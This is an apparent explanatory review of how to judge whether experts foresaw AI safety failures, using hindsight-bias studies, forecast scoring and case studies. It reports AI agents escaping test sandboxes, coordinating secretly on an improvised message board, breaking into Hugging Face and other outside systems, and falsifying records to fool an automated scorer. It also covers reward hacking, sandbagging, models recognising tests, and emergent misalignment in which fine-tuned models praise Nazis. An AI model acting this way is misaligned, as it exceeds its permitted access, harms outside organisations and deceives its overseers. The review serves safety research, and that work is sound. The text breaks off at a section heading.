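# Unanimous expert surprise as evidence in reviews of AI safety failures

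## What it can mean when no expert expected a failure

Companies that develop advanced AI models test them before release for ways they could cause harm. Sometimes a model does something harmful that none of the testers expected. In September 2026 Anthropic published its analysis of four incidents in which its Claude models entered the systems of real outside organisations during hacking exercises. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic wrote that its pre-release testing "did not anticipate" the incidents.

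A failure that no expert expected raises questions about the testers as well as the model. The failure may simply have been unlikely, the experts may all have relied on the same false assumption, or someone may have foreseen the problem and not been heard. Each explanation calls for a different fix, and a developer that chooses the wrong one can spend a lot of money on testing and still be surprised again in the same way.

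### How developers check a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. An evaluator is a person, team or automated system that tests such a model or assesses its risks, before or during use. Developers publish many of the results in a "system card" released with the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, is more than 200 pages long and covers most of the evaluation methods now in use.

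Capability tests measure what a model can do on fixed tasks, and evaluators compare the score with a threshold chosen in advance. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. OpenAI also rates its models by capability level, and in 2026 GPT-6 Astra became the first it rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. A high score is good evidence that an ability exists if the task measures what it is supposed to. (Anthropic plans to retire one of its biology tests because it doubts that the scores track what would work in a laboratory.) A low score is weaker evidence of safety, because models in experiments have performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere, a pattern known as sandbagging (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report*). Capability tests are also little evidence of how a model will choose to act,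 such as whether a model that can break into a computer will do so when nobody has asked.

A red team is a group of people or AI systems assigned to find ways a model can fail or cause harm. Unlike a fixed test, a red team can change its approach as it learns, and its results depend heavily on who is on it. When Anthropic asked specialists to rate from 0 to 4 how much Mythos 5.1 helped them plan a chemical attack, two put it on a par with a knowledgeable expert and a third gave it 0. The results of automated red teams vary as much. The security firm Gray Swan built an automated attacker that hides hostile instructions in material the model reads while coding. It succeeded in 9% of attempts against Fable 5.1 without extra safeguards. A stronger version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 57% on the same 40 scenarios.

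A red team can prove that a weakness exists but cannot prove that there are none, as CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, noted in 2025 after a workshop on AI testing. CSET also pointed out that the developer predicts its model's effects before the exercise begins, and that these predictions determine who joins the red team and which scenarios they try. The red team's instructions are therefore likely to omit any failure the developer has not imagined.

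Alignment audits check whether a model acts in ways that its developers and users do not want. In Anthropic's automated audit, one AI model plays out a scenario with the model under study, and another scores the result. The audit of Mythos 5.1 ran about 4,100 sessions based on about 2,100 scenario descriptions, most of them written by hand. That coverage is wide, but it is limited to what the scenarios include. Anthropic lists seven possible blind spots, including very long tasks, settings with several AI agents, and tasks that a model cannot complete without breaking out of its test environment. The models that ran and scored the scenarios were also both versions of Claude Mythos 5, so both could miss whatever that model tends to overlook. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use. This weakens audits in general, because good behaviour in a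 test that the model has recognised is only weak evidence of how it behaves in real use.

Written risk assessments combine this evidence into an argument about how dangerous the model is overall. The most formal version is the safety case, which argues that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Writing the argument down lets others challenge its premises, but only the ones somebody thought to state. After the 2026 incidents, Anthropic raised its rating of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty.

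Outside evaluators can catch what the developer's own staff miss. One of Anthropic's partners ran thousands of trials on Fable 5.1 and found that in one of them the model had exploited a flaw to read files outside its sandbox, the isolated environment it was supposed to stay in. The partner then searched its older records and found that the earlier Fable 5 had done the same thing on the same test. Anthropic's internal evaluations had not detected the behavior.

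How much outsiders can contribute depends on what they are allowed to see and publish. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from the written report alone, and Anthropic held a veto, which it did not use. Their organisation, METR, an independent evaluator of frontier models, later had far wider access to study how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. METR published its conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Outsiders do sometimes publish disagreements with the developer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but argues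 that they may already have crossed an early warning threshold. Such a dissent is worth recording because, if the models later proved to have crossed the threshold, it would show that not every expert had been surprised.

These checks leave gaps even when combined. Bengio and colleagues write that testing before release cannot anticipate every way a model may fail, and that a red team finding no risks does not show that the risks are low. Some failures will therefore get past everyone, so a failure that no expert expected is not by itself proof of bad work.

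### What counts as surprise

The less likely an evaluator thought an event was, the more it surprises them. Surprise differs from alarm, which is a reaction to how bad the event is, and from regret, which is a judgement about a decision. The three often occur together, but an evaluator who had put the chance of a break-in at 40% would be alarmed when it happened and not much surprised. A harmless oddity they had given a 1% chance would surprise them without alarming them.

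Anthropic expresses alarm, regret and surprise in its account of the 2026 incidents. The company was "most concerned" by one of them, now thinks it was a mistake to leave certain material out of that model's training, and had not anticipated the incidents. Only the surprise is direct evidence about what the evaluators had believed.

Surprise is unanimous when no relevant evaluator named a failure in advance or gave it more than a very low probability. This definition covers both evaluators who considered the failure and judged it unlikely and evaluators who never thought of it. Those in the first group had a reason for their judgment, which a reviewer can ask for and assess. Those in the second group made no estimate, so better training in estimating probabilities would not have helped them.

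Test records alone don't show a reviewer whether evaluators failed to think of a situation or thought of it and didn't test it. Anthropic states that it had never tested a hacking exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real and had no solution within the permitted scope. But an evaluator can think of a situation and leave it out because it seems remote or costs too much to build. Published lists of blind spots can be incomplete in the same way. Before releasing the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had an AI model compare the draft with the company's internal discussions. The model reported that the draft's list of blind spots left out some gaps that staff had already identified. Anthropic replied that the main discussion had concerned behaviours so rare that no feasible number of test sessions could characterise them, which it regards as an inherent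 limit of such testing. Staff had evidently considered a class of failure that a reader of the published list would have assumed they had missed.

### Three explanations of a unanimous miss

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted in a way that could have caused it. The OECD's definition, which *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adopts, is narrower. It covers only events that led to harm, and the OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to harm a "hazard". A post-incident review investigates what happened, why it happened, and why nobody prevented it.

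Ezell and colleagues offer a scheme for investigating the first two of those matters. They look for causes in how developers built the system, the circumstances in which it was working, and errors in how it understood its task or acted on it. To test these possibilities, investigators need logs of the system's activity, its technical documentation and details of the tools it used. To explain why the evaluators failed to foresee the incident, a reviewer needs separate records of the evaluators' own work, such as test plans, estimates and internal messages.

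The failure may have been an unlikely event that the experts had assessed correctly. Suppose that evaluators list 200 independent ways in which a model could fail and correctly give each a 1% chance of happening within a year. They should expect two of the failures to occur. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, and whichever one it is will surprise everybody who accepted the list. The right response is for the evaluators to keep their estimates and for the developer to work on safeguards that help whichever failure comes next, such as cutting test machines off from the internet and checking that they are cut off. Rebuilding the whole test programme around the latest accident would probably make it worse, by drawing attention away from the other 199 possible failures. This is also the most comfortable explanation for everyone involved, which is a reason to ask for evidence.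 It fits best where evaluators can produce an estimate from before the event and the reasoning behind it.

When no expert expected a failure, the evaluators may have a **shared blind spot**. They all miss a kind of failure for the same reason, so adding more of the same evaluators does not help. Anthropic describes an example from its own training process. Staff check the practice tasks on which a model trains to make sure it cannot earn rewards by cheating. The checks missed some computer-use tasks that rewarded the model for things like guessing passwords. Anthropic had run the checks with older, less capable models that could not find the tricks, and it had not rechecked old tasks when its procedure improved. Another hundred runs of the same check would probably have passed the same tasks. When staff later audited every computer-use environment, they flagged about half. A different kind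 of check has helped since, one that gives the testing models much more computing time and uses purpose-built prompts and tools.

Human experts can share a blind spot just as easily. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) recall the intelligence failure before the 1973 Yom Kippur War, when analysts unanimously agreed that Arab troop movements posed no threat. Israeli intelligence afterwards set up a unit to argue against the prevailing view. Correcting a shared blind spot requires evaluators like these, who start from different assumptions. Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red teaming has largely lost this purpose and now looks for flaws in finished models instead of questioning the assumptions behind them. If they are right, a developer could double its red teams without correcting its blind spots.

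Sometimes someone did expect the failure but could not reach or persuade the people who decide, so the surprise only looks unanimous. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 blamed a "failure to connect the dots". More testing does not help an organisation in this position, because it only produces more findings for the same people to overlook. The organisation needs a written record of warnings, someone with the duty to answer them, and protection for whoever raises them. Majumdar and colleagues recount that the US Department of Defense responded to the attacks by creating formal red teams. Red teams are good at producing a second interpretation, but they do not by themselves carry a warning from one office to another, so they seem better suited to the failure of 1973 than to that of 2001.

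Real cases are seldom this tidy. Before the 2026 incidents, Anthropic had already described milder forms of the same behaviour in earlier system cards. Its tests had also shown a small decline in alignment in the version of Claude Mythos 5 that it chose to release, but it judged the decline to be within normal variation. These were signs, and the evaluators' assumptions affected how they read them, but neither sign predicted that a model would break into a stranger's computer, and calling them ignored warnings would go too far. A shared blind spot can itself cause people to dismiss a warning, because colleagues who are all sure that something is harmless will discount the one report that it isn't.

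A reviewer first checks what each expert expected before the incident, and with what probability. If nobody expected the failure, she asks how much that proves, given how many evaluators there were and how much they relied on the same information. Next she looks for the assumption they shared and for other failures it may have led them to miss. She needs to do this before she can advise on which red teams to add and how to question the experts next time.

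## Establishing whether anyone foresaw the failure

After an AI incident, it is easy to find both people who say they saw it coming and people who say nobody could have. Most of them are speaking from memory, and all of them know the outcome. To find out what experts expected, a reviewer has to rely on records from before the incident and, before reading them, decide what would count as foreseeing it.

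### Fixing the description, then collecting documents

The reviewer starts by writing several descriptions of the failure, because more than one can be correct. The descriptions differ in how specific they are (their level of description), from a broad class ("a model under test interferes with outside systems") to the exact sequence of events.

The level of detail in the description of a failure matters because a specific description can never be more probable than a broader one that contains it. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 60% chance that a model will escape its test environment within a year. If one does, he gives a 20% chance that it will break into an outside company, and if that happens, a 5% chance that hundreds of agents will be doing it together. The probability he gives the whole sequence is 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.6%. If it happens, he can truthfully say that he expected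 the escape and was astonished by what followed. A reviewer who reads his notes before choosing how to describe the failure can therefore conclude either that he foresaw it or that he didn't.

A sensible rule is to count a failure as foreseen if someone described it specifically enough to have changed a decision, had the description been taken seriously. A developer can justify cutting test machines off from the internet if it believes a model might misuse a connection, even if it doesn't know which company the model would attack. Other decisions require a more specific description. Staff deciding whether to stop a running test may need to have already considered what it means when agents that should be working separately start exchanging messages.

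Once the descriptions are fixed, she collects dated documents, including test plans, test proposals that managers turned down, risk assessments, e-mails, chat messages, alert logs and incident tickets. She notes who wrote each one, when, who received it, what it predicted and whether it gave a probability. She does this before interviewing anyone so that she can check what people tell her against the documents, and because records can disappear. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that several state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its internal documents after the incident at the centre of this section.

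The reviewer should also keep warnings about failures that never happened. If a team raised forty warnings in a year and one of them resembles the incident, reading only that warning makes the team look more prescient than it was.

She can then sort the evidence into four grades:

1. Never conceived: no document describes the failure, and nobody proposed a test for it.
2. Conceived but thought unlikely: someone described the failure and gave it a low probability, or dismissed it in words.
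3. Expected but not tested: someone thought it a real possibility, but no test or safeguard followed.
4. Observed but not passed on: someone saw the failure or a milder form of it, but the news did not reach the people who could have acted.

If even one relevant evaluator expected the failure or had already seen it, the surprise was not unanimous. The reviewer therefore grades each person or team separately. She also treats "never conceived" as provisional, because people may have raised the worry in conversation without writing it down.

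### Why interviews cannot establish foresight

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an event more predictable once its outcome is known. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured it in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). In the first of three experiments, students read a short passage about the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. One group read only the passage. Fischhoff told each of four other groups that a different outcome had happened, so most of them heard something false.

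| Outcome | Average estimate without outcome information | Average estimate by students told it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Every group raised its estimate for the outcome it believed had occurred. The last row matters most to a reviewer because it concerns the outcome that students without outcome information thought least likely, and the estimate for it more than doubled. Most surprises in AI testing start from probabilities far lower than 12%. The experiment doesn't show how far those estimates would move, but it is clear enough that they would rise.

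People show hindsight bias even when asked to set aside what they know. In his second experiment, Fischhoff asked students who knew the outcome to answer as they would have without knowing it, and they still overestimated what they would have known. In the third, he asked students to estimate the answers of others who had not heard the outcome, and they overestimated what those students knew too. Witnesses in a review may therefore overstate what they would have known before the failure, and the reviewer is likely to think that the evaluators should have known more than they could have.

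People's memories of their own predictions are also unreliable. In *"I Knew It Would Happen"* (1975), Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later to recall their estimates. When students believed an event had happened, they generally remembered giving it a higher probability than they had.

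An engineer who says in August that she was worried in May may be right, but she might sincerely say much the same if her worry in May had been faint. Reviewers can't tell which is true by interviewing her, but they often can from a message dated in May.

Fear, by contrast, can keep people from saying that they foresaw a failure. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, two of whom had worked on its investigation of the incident described below. In a public letter, reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), the three wrote that communications about the firings were making colleagues "afraid to speak". OpenAI said that the three had repeatedly broken its rules on handling information, and it did not link the dismissals to the incident. Whoever is right, a reviewer interviewing staff that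 autumn could not have treated their silence as evidence that they hadn't foreseen the incident.

Interviews are still worth doing once reviewers have the documents. Interviewees can explain ambiguous phrases and the reasons for decisions, and can point reviewers to more documents. When someone says "I always thought this would happen", it is useful to ask where they wrote it down and who received it.

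Documents don't remove hindsight bias altogether, because the reviewer reads them knowing what happened. Fischhoff found that knowing the outcome changed which facts in a passage students considered relevant. A vague message about network settings can look like a prediction of the failure to someone searching for one. One remedy is to mix the apparent warnings with ordinary messages from the same months and give them all to readers who don't know the outcome. Such readers are hard to find for a famous incident, but an AI model whose training data end before the event might be a substitute.

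### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models ran as agents, each working through a long task on its own with software tools. OpenAI had intended to isolate them from one another and from the internet. Most of the activity came from an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release, but a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part.

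The best account of the scale comes from three outside investigators, two from METR and one from the research group Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board in less than a week. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

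OpenAI's August technical report describes the earlier signals. Agents started leaving each other messages on 12 May, during training. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

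Late on 4 July, the agents' activity brought down the internal service they were using as a message board. Responders investigated the next day and found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. The responders took it offline, fixed the weaknesses they had found, and reported one to the software's developer. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. By 8 July agents had set up a new message board and reached the internet again, and by 11 July they were inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know that the message board existed or understand the significance of the agents' communication.

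Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. On 17 July OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own models until 20 July. That enquiry is stronger evidence of surprise than later interviews, because it is dated, was not produced for a reviewer, and would be hard to explain if the people who made it had suspected their own models.

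The late-May sighting is the easiest to grade. A team saw agents communicating and reaching the internet, but more than a month later the leaders of incident response did not know about the message board. At that level of detail, the team observed the failure, but the information was not passed on, or not passed far enough.

The alert of 27 June is harder to grade. The information did reach people who could have recommended stopping the test, and they recommended letting it continue. The grade is "conceived but thought unlikely" if they considered that the agents might attack an outside company and judged it improbable, and "never conceived" if the idea never came up. Choosing between the two requires knowing the on-call staff's reasoning, which OpenAI has not published. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the company's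 report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. The outside investigators can't supply it because their agreed scope excluded the events of May and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

After the outage, the responders evidently treated what they had found as a security flaw. They promptly closed the routes the agents had used, but the agents were just as ready to look for other routes when testing resumed.

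Two employees also warned OpenAI executives by e-mail months before the incident, raising concerns that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which carries a New York Times report. Executives answered that testing had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the employees say that no extra safeguards followed. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems, according to The Straits Times (2026), which ran the article under the same headline.

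Those e-mails are the right sort of evidence, because employees wrote them before the event and the newspaper's reporters saw them. The employees foresaw that OpenAI might fail to notice trouble in a test, which is a narrower prediction than the headline suggests. Nothing in the published account shows that they predicted agents would cooperate or attack another company.

Other claims are only leads. In a letter to OpenAI, US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) quoted an unnamed employee who told Time magazine that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. The employee said this after the attack and gave no dates, so a reviewer can't grade it. Blumenthal asked OpenAI for a list of every such incident, which a reviewer would also want. He also asked about nearly 20,000 messages that outside researchers found on an abandoned German website, apparently posted by OpenAI's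 agents. The researchers suggest that OpenAI knew about the messages by June and cut off the agents' access. If internal documents confirm that, another group of people had seen agents coordinating in secret, this time on the public internet.

When OpenAI staff searched the records of old training runs after the attack, they found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings for weaknesses as one of the runs went on, and that their more serious unauthorised communication had also increased. The evidence had existed since the spring, but apparently nobody had checked it for these patterns. A reviewer should put unread logs in a separate note about what the company could have found if it had looked, rather than grade them as observations.

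OpenAI also reports that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That may well be true, but OpenAI expanded the system after learning what to look for, so the result is little evidence of what staff could have been expected to notice in June.

### How the answer depends on the description

Different descriptions of the same incident produce different grades.

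| Description of the failure | Who had it in view before the attack | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI might not notice trouble in its tests | Two employees, in e-mails to executives | Expected, but no safeguard followed |
| Agents under test reach the internet without permission | An internal team, in late May | Observed but not passed on |
| Agents that should be separate exchange messages | The same team in late May, and responders on 27 June | Observed, though leaders were unaware in early July |
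| Models under test break into another company | Outside writers, in general terms; no published OpenAI document | Conceived outside the company, unknown inside it |
| More than a thousand agents communicate, and about 700 join an attack | Nobody on the public record | Never conceived, unless a document turns up |

Every row is accurate, but a company that wanted to call the incident unforeseeable would choose the last one, and a critic who wanted to call it negligent would choose one of the first three. The rule is to use the broadest description that would have changed a decision, so the rows about internet access and messages matter most here. Someone who took either of them seriously in late May had enough reason to halt the tests and find out what the agents were doing. At that level of description, the surprise was not unanimous, and the first thing to fix is how teams share observations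 with each other.

OpenAI partly concedes this, writing that "with the benefit of hindsight" some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The reference to hindsight is fair for a single odd message in May, which looks important now because we know what followed, but less so for 27 June, when responders had already found the message board and linked it to a hacking test in progress.

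A reviewer should still record the last row as a separate surprise with its own grade, because a team that had planned for a lone agent escaping would not have been prepared for hundreds of agents pooling what they learned.

### Was the incident predictable?

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued soon after OpenAI's announcement that nothing about the incident was "conceptually new or surprising". In *The Hugging Face Incident* (2026), he reasoned that models had been cheating on tests for years and had recently become as good at hacking as the best humans, so hacking in order to cheat was a natural next step. He cited *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario he helped write, which argued that training models to complete complex tasks would give them goals based on success at those tasks, and that they might pursue those goals in ways their developers never intended. He called the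 attack "the world's most predictable thing" in a second post, *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* (2026).

Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that observers saw the incident as the first real-world instance of a loss-of-control scenario that researchers had long worried about.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, by contrast, wrote afterwards that she had been badly wrong about five things when the investigation began. She had pictured a few agents breaking out separately, or one agent with several helpers, rather than anything like 1,200. She had suspected that press reports of agents leaving each other notes were a garbled version of something innocent. She had assumed that the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test, but most of them were looking for information about how the test was scored. She also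 had not expected agents to risk failing their own tasks for the group, or to put so much work into falsifying the records of what they had done.

Cotra made these guesses after learning that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, so they were not forecasts of the incident. She filled in the rest from what she knew of AI systems. This makes her mistakes more telling in one respect, because a specialist in AI risk who knew the outcome still imagined something much smaller and simpler than what had happened. She was also writing from memory, but hindsight bias usually leads people to remember having known more than they did, so an admission of error is easier to believe than a claim of foresight.

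Alexander's first post gives some support to her account because it is a dated record containing some of the same mistakes. In his version, the AI went to Hugging Face for the answer key, and he wondered in a footnote whether one model had been using the other as a helper. He also asked whether a smarter model would have tried to hide what it had done, but the agents had already been working on ways to do that, mainly to fool the test's automated scorer.

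Alexander misjudged much of what had happened, but he could still consistently call the incident predictable because he was talking about the class of event. He is right about the class, and he can point to *AI 2027*, published in 2025, which is more evidence than most people who claim foresight can offer. A developer that knew its models cheated on tests, and knew how well they could hack, did not need a detailed forecast to justify stronger isolation. But "predictable" is vague without a probability and a date, and *AI 2027* did not specifically predict an incident on OpenAI's test machines in July 2026.

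Alexander is less convincing when he infers what other people expected. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly said that the attack was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". Alexander took that to mean that the attack had surprised Altman, and was baffled, since Altman knows the literature on AI risk. But a visceral feeling is at least as likely to be alarm as surprise, so the remark is poor evidence of what Altman had expected.

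Cotra is right that the details changed how serious the incident was. Wijk and colleagues judge that the agents together reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability would probably not have reached, even if it had run for a long time. Someone who had foreseen this kind of failure but imagined an agent acting alone would have underestimated both the danger and the defences needed.

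Even a correct prediction may be of little use to the people on duty. In January 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, later one of the outside investigators, and Buck Shlegeris argued in an essay called *Catching AIs red-handed* that once a developer catches a model trying to escape, the model's chances of success fall sharply, partly because the developer can use the first case to search for others. Valentine (2026), in *Wargames inform present policy, not future incident response*, calls the essay "remarkably prescient" but struggles to see how it could have helped anyone handle the incident. He argues that by the time responders can use such advice, they have direct evidence and the advice is obvious.

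Valentine's argument assumes that responders will recognise the evidence when they see it. On 27 June, responders at OpenAI found agents using an improvised message board during a hacking test and let the test continue. Greenblatt and Shlegeris had recommended searching for further cases, but the need to do so was evidently not obvious to everyone that day. The episode also shows a gap in the 2024 essay. Catching an AI reduces its chances of success only if somebody realises they have caught it, which at OpenAI took until 19 July.

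Valentine is more convincing about where to apply foresight. He compares such writing with military wargames, which he thinks are useful when they change present policy. An engineer answering an alert at night probably won't consult an essay addressed to a future investigator. A standing order to stop any test in which agents communicate through an unapproved channel would have applied on 27 June, and someone could have written it without foreseeing 1,200 agents. OpenAI is now drafting rules like this. Unauthorised coordination between agents will be one trigger for escalation, and staff will be expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

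## Measuring surprise with forecasts recorded in advance

A forecast recorded before the event is the best evidence of surprise a reviewer can have, because it contains a description of the failure, a probability and a date, and hindsight bias cannot alter it afterwards. People seldom write e-mails or incident tickets to predict anything, so a reviewer who finds one that mentions the failure often can't tell whether its author put the chance at 2% or 40%. Recording a forecast takes perhaps half an hour of each evaluator's time.

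### How to collect a forecast

The organiser begins by describing the experiment or deployment without its result. For a hacking test, this would cover the model, its tools, how many agents will run and for how long, and what separates them from the internet. Forecasters should know as much as the people running the test. Otherwise they may give a failure a low probability only because they didn't know about, for example, an open network connection.

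If the result already exists, asking for forecasts gives a hint, because people asked about an obscure experiment will guess that something odd happened. Mixing the real result with other plausible experiments and outcomes weakens the hint.

Before showing anyone a list of outcomes, the organiser should ask each evaluator to write down what might happen. Once evaluators have read that agents might break into another company, they can't show that they would have thought of it themselves. The open answers help distinguish evaluators who never thought of a failure from those who considered it unlikely.

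Evaluators then list possible outcomes, with probabilities that add up to 100%. For the hacking test, the agents might stay inside the test environment, reach the internet without entering any outside system, enter an outside system, or do "something else". The probability of "something else" is called the catch-all probability, and it covers outcomes that nobody has listed. An evaluator who sets it to zero is claiming that the list is complete.

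The outcomes must be precise enough that two people who disagree about AI would agree on which one occurred. "The model becomes misaligned" is too vague. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares models on eight separate behaviours and finds that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can differ markedly in which behaviours have changed. A model with a low overall rate can also have changed greatly in one behaviour. It is better to ask forecasters separate yes-or-no questions about, say, deception and harmful advice, each with a threshold and a comparison with the same model before training.

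Evaluators should answer before they discuss the questions, and the organiser should keep every individual answer and its reasons where nobody can edit them. An average of 5% among twenty people may mean that all of them said 5%, or that nineteen said 0% and one said 100%.

### Scoring the answers

Suppose that in early 2025 an organiser had told two evaluators, Ana and Ben, that a team was about to train a leading AI model to write code with security flaws and then ask it questions unrelated to code. Ana and Ben's answers are invented, but the experiment was real.

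| Outcome | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Normal behaviour outside coding | 60% | 35% |
| General loss of ability or coherence | 20% | 20% |
| Bad behaviour only on computer security | 14% | 20% |
| Harmful or hostile answers on unrelated topics | 1% | 10% |
| Something else | 5% | 15% |

The model gave harmful and hostile answers on unrelated topics. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for checking weather forecasts, adds up the squared differences between the probability given to each outcome and its result, counted as 1 if it occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Ana's score is 0.60² + 0.20² + 0.14² + (1 − 0.01)² + 0.05², or about 1.40, and Ben's is about 1.04. Both did worse than someone who knew nothing and gave each outcome 20%, who would have scored 0.80.

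The log score, −ln(*p*), uses only the probability *p* that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. It is 4.61 for Ana, 2.30 for Ben and 1.61 for the person who knew nothing. Lower is again better.

The log score is more useful than the Brier score for measuring surprise because it distinguishes between very low probabilities. If Ana had given the true outcome 0.1% instead of 1% and moved the difference to "something else", her Brier score would have risen only from 1.40 to 1.42, but her log score would have risen from 4.61 to 6.91. An evaluator who gave the true outcome 0% gets an infinite score, which is harsh but consistent with having claimed that it could not happen.

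Both scores reward honest answers. On a yes-or-no question, the usual Brier score is the squared error in the probability of "yes", so always answering 50% scores 0.25. An evaluator who believes the probability is *p* but reports *q* expects a penalty of *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is smallest when *q* = *p*. She gains nothing by misreporting her belief, provided she cares more about her score than about other effects of her forecast, such as delaying a release.

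An evaluator with good judgement can still get a bad score on one forecast, because a failure she rightly puts at 1% will sometimes happen. Checking whether the things she rates at 10% happen about one time in ten takes many forecasts.

### Emergent misalignment and the survey about it

The best-documented case of surprise in AI research is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly in many unrelated ways. Betley, Warncke and colleagues announced the discovery in February 2025 and later published a fuller account in *Nature*, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model a little further, using 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code that contained an unmentioned security flaw.

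The model learned to write insecure code, as intended. It also asserted that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave dangerous advice in answer to innocent questions. On eight questions unrelated to code, 20% of its answers were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. The rate was about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1.

Betley and colleagues then changed one thing at a time. Training on secure code did not produce the effect. Training on the same insecure code mostly did not produce it either when the user had asked for that code, for example to teach a security class. Training on sequences of numbers with negative associations, such as 666, produced it in some conditions.

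The team found this by accident, according to an account by Jan Betley that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his blog post *On Emergent Misalignment*. The researchers had trained the insecure models for an earlier project on whether models can describe their own learned behaviour. When asked whether they were aligned with human values, the models rated themselves poorly, and the team decided to check.

Before publishing, the team surveyed researchers who did not know the results. Respondents read a long list of possible experimental findings that mixed the real ones with plausible alternatives, and judged how surprising each would be. Owain Evans, a co-author, reported that they found the real results "highly surprising", especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans. He called it "a little survey" in the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas,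 and subliminal learning*.

Neither description includes the number of respondents, how the team chose them, the scale they used or how much they disagreed. The mixed list was a good design because it made the real findings harder to guess. But "highly surprising" could mean a probability of 1% or 15%, so nobody can compute a score from it. Respondents also judged results they were given, so the survey can't show how many would have thought of the effect unprompted. Still, the survey is enough to refute the claim that everybody in the field expected the effect.

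People made that claim almost at once. One commenter told Evans that the result was straightforward, since the team had deliberately trained the model to work against its users. Evans cited the survey, and the commenter replied that he disagreed with the researchers in it. Others were more candid. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, said he would not have predicted the outcome. Another commenter had expected a general loss of ability and some narrow hacking tendencies, which is close to the middle of Ana's list. Colin Fraser said that he had predicted the result and was "still surprised". According to Mowshowitz, Fraser had predicted that interfering with some of a model's preferences would disturb others unpredictably. That was right, but too general to give anyone a reason to test for praise of Hitler.

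Mowshowitz's post also contains a proper forecast, made by the AI model Claude 3.7. After he discussed the paper with it, he recorded its estimate of an 85% chance that the effect would also appear in a base model, one that has not yet had the training that turns it into an assistant. Betley and colleagues later found the effect in a base model, which gives the forecast a yes-or-no Brier score of 0.02 and a log score of 0.16. These scores need a qualification because the forecast did not specify how the questions would be asked. The base model answered every question with code, so the team had to embed the questions in a template for a web application. They caution that the distinction between insecure code and broader misalignment is less clear in this setting.

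Experts still disagreed about how surprising the result was after they knew it. In the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published with the paper, one referee called the jump from insecure code to misanthropy "very surprising". Another thought it unsurprising, because researchers had shown in 2024 that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses requests. On this view, a narrow dataset could easily undo refusal everywhere. But the models trained on insecure code generally still refused openly harmful requests, so the earlier finding explains less than the referee supposed. According to the paper's supplementary information, nobody had predicted this type of behaviour, as far as its authors knew. The referees' disagreement shows how little judgements made after the result can settle without forecasts from before the experiment.

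### How strange the effect looks now

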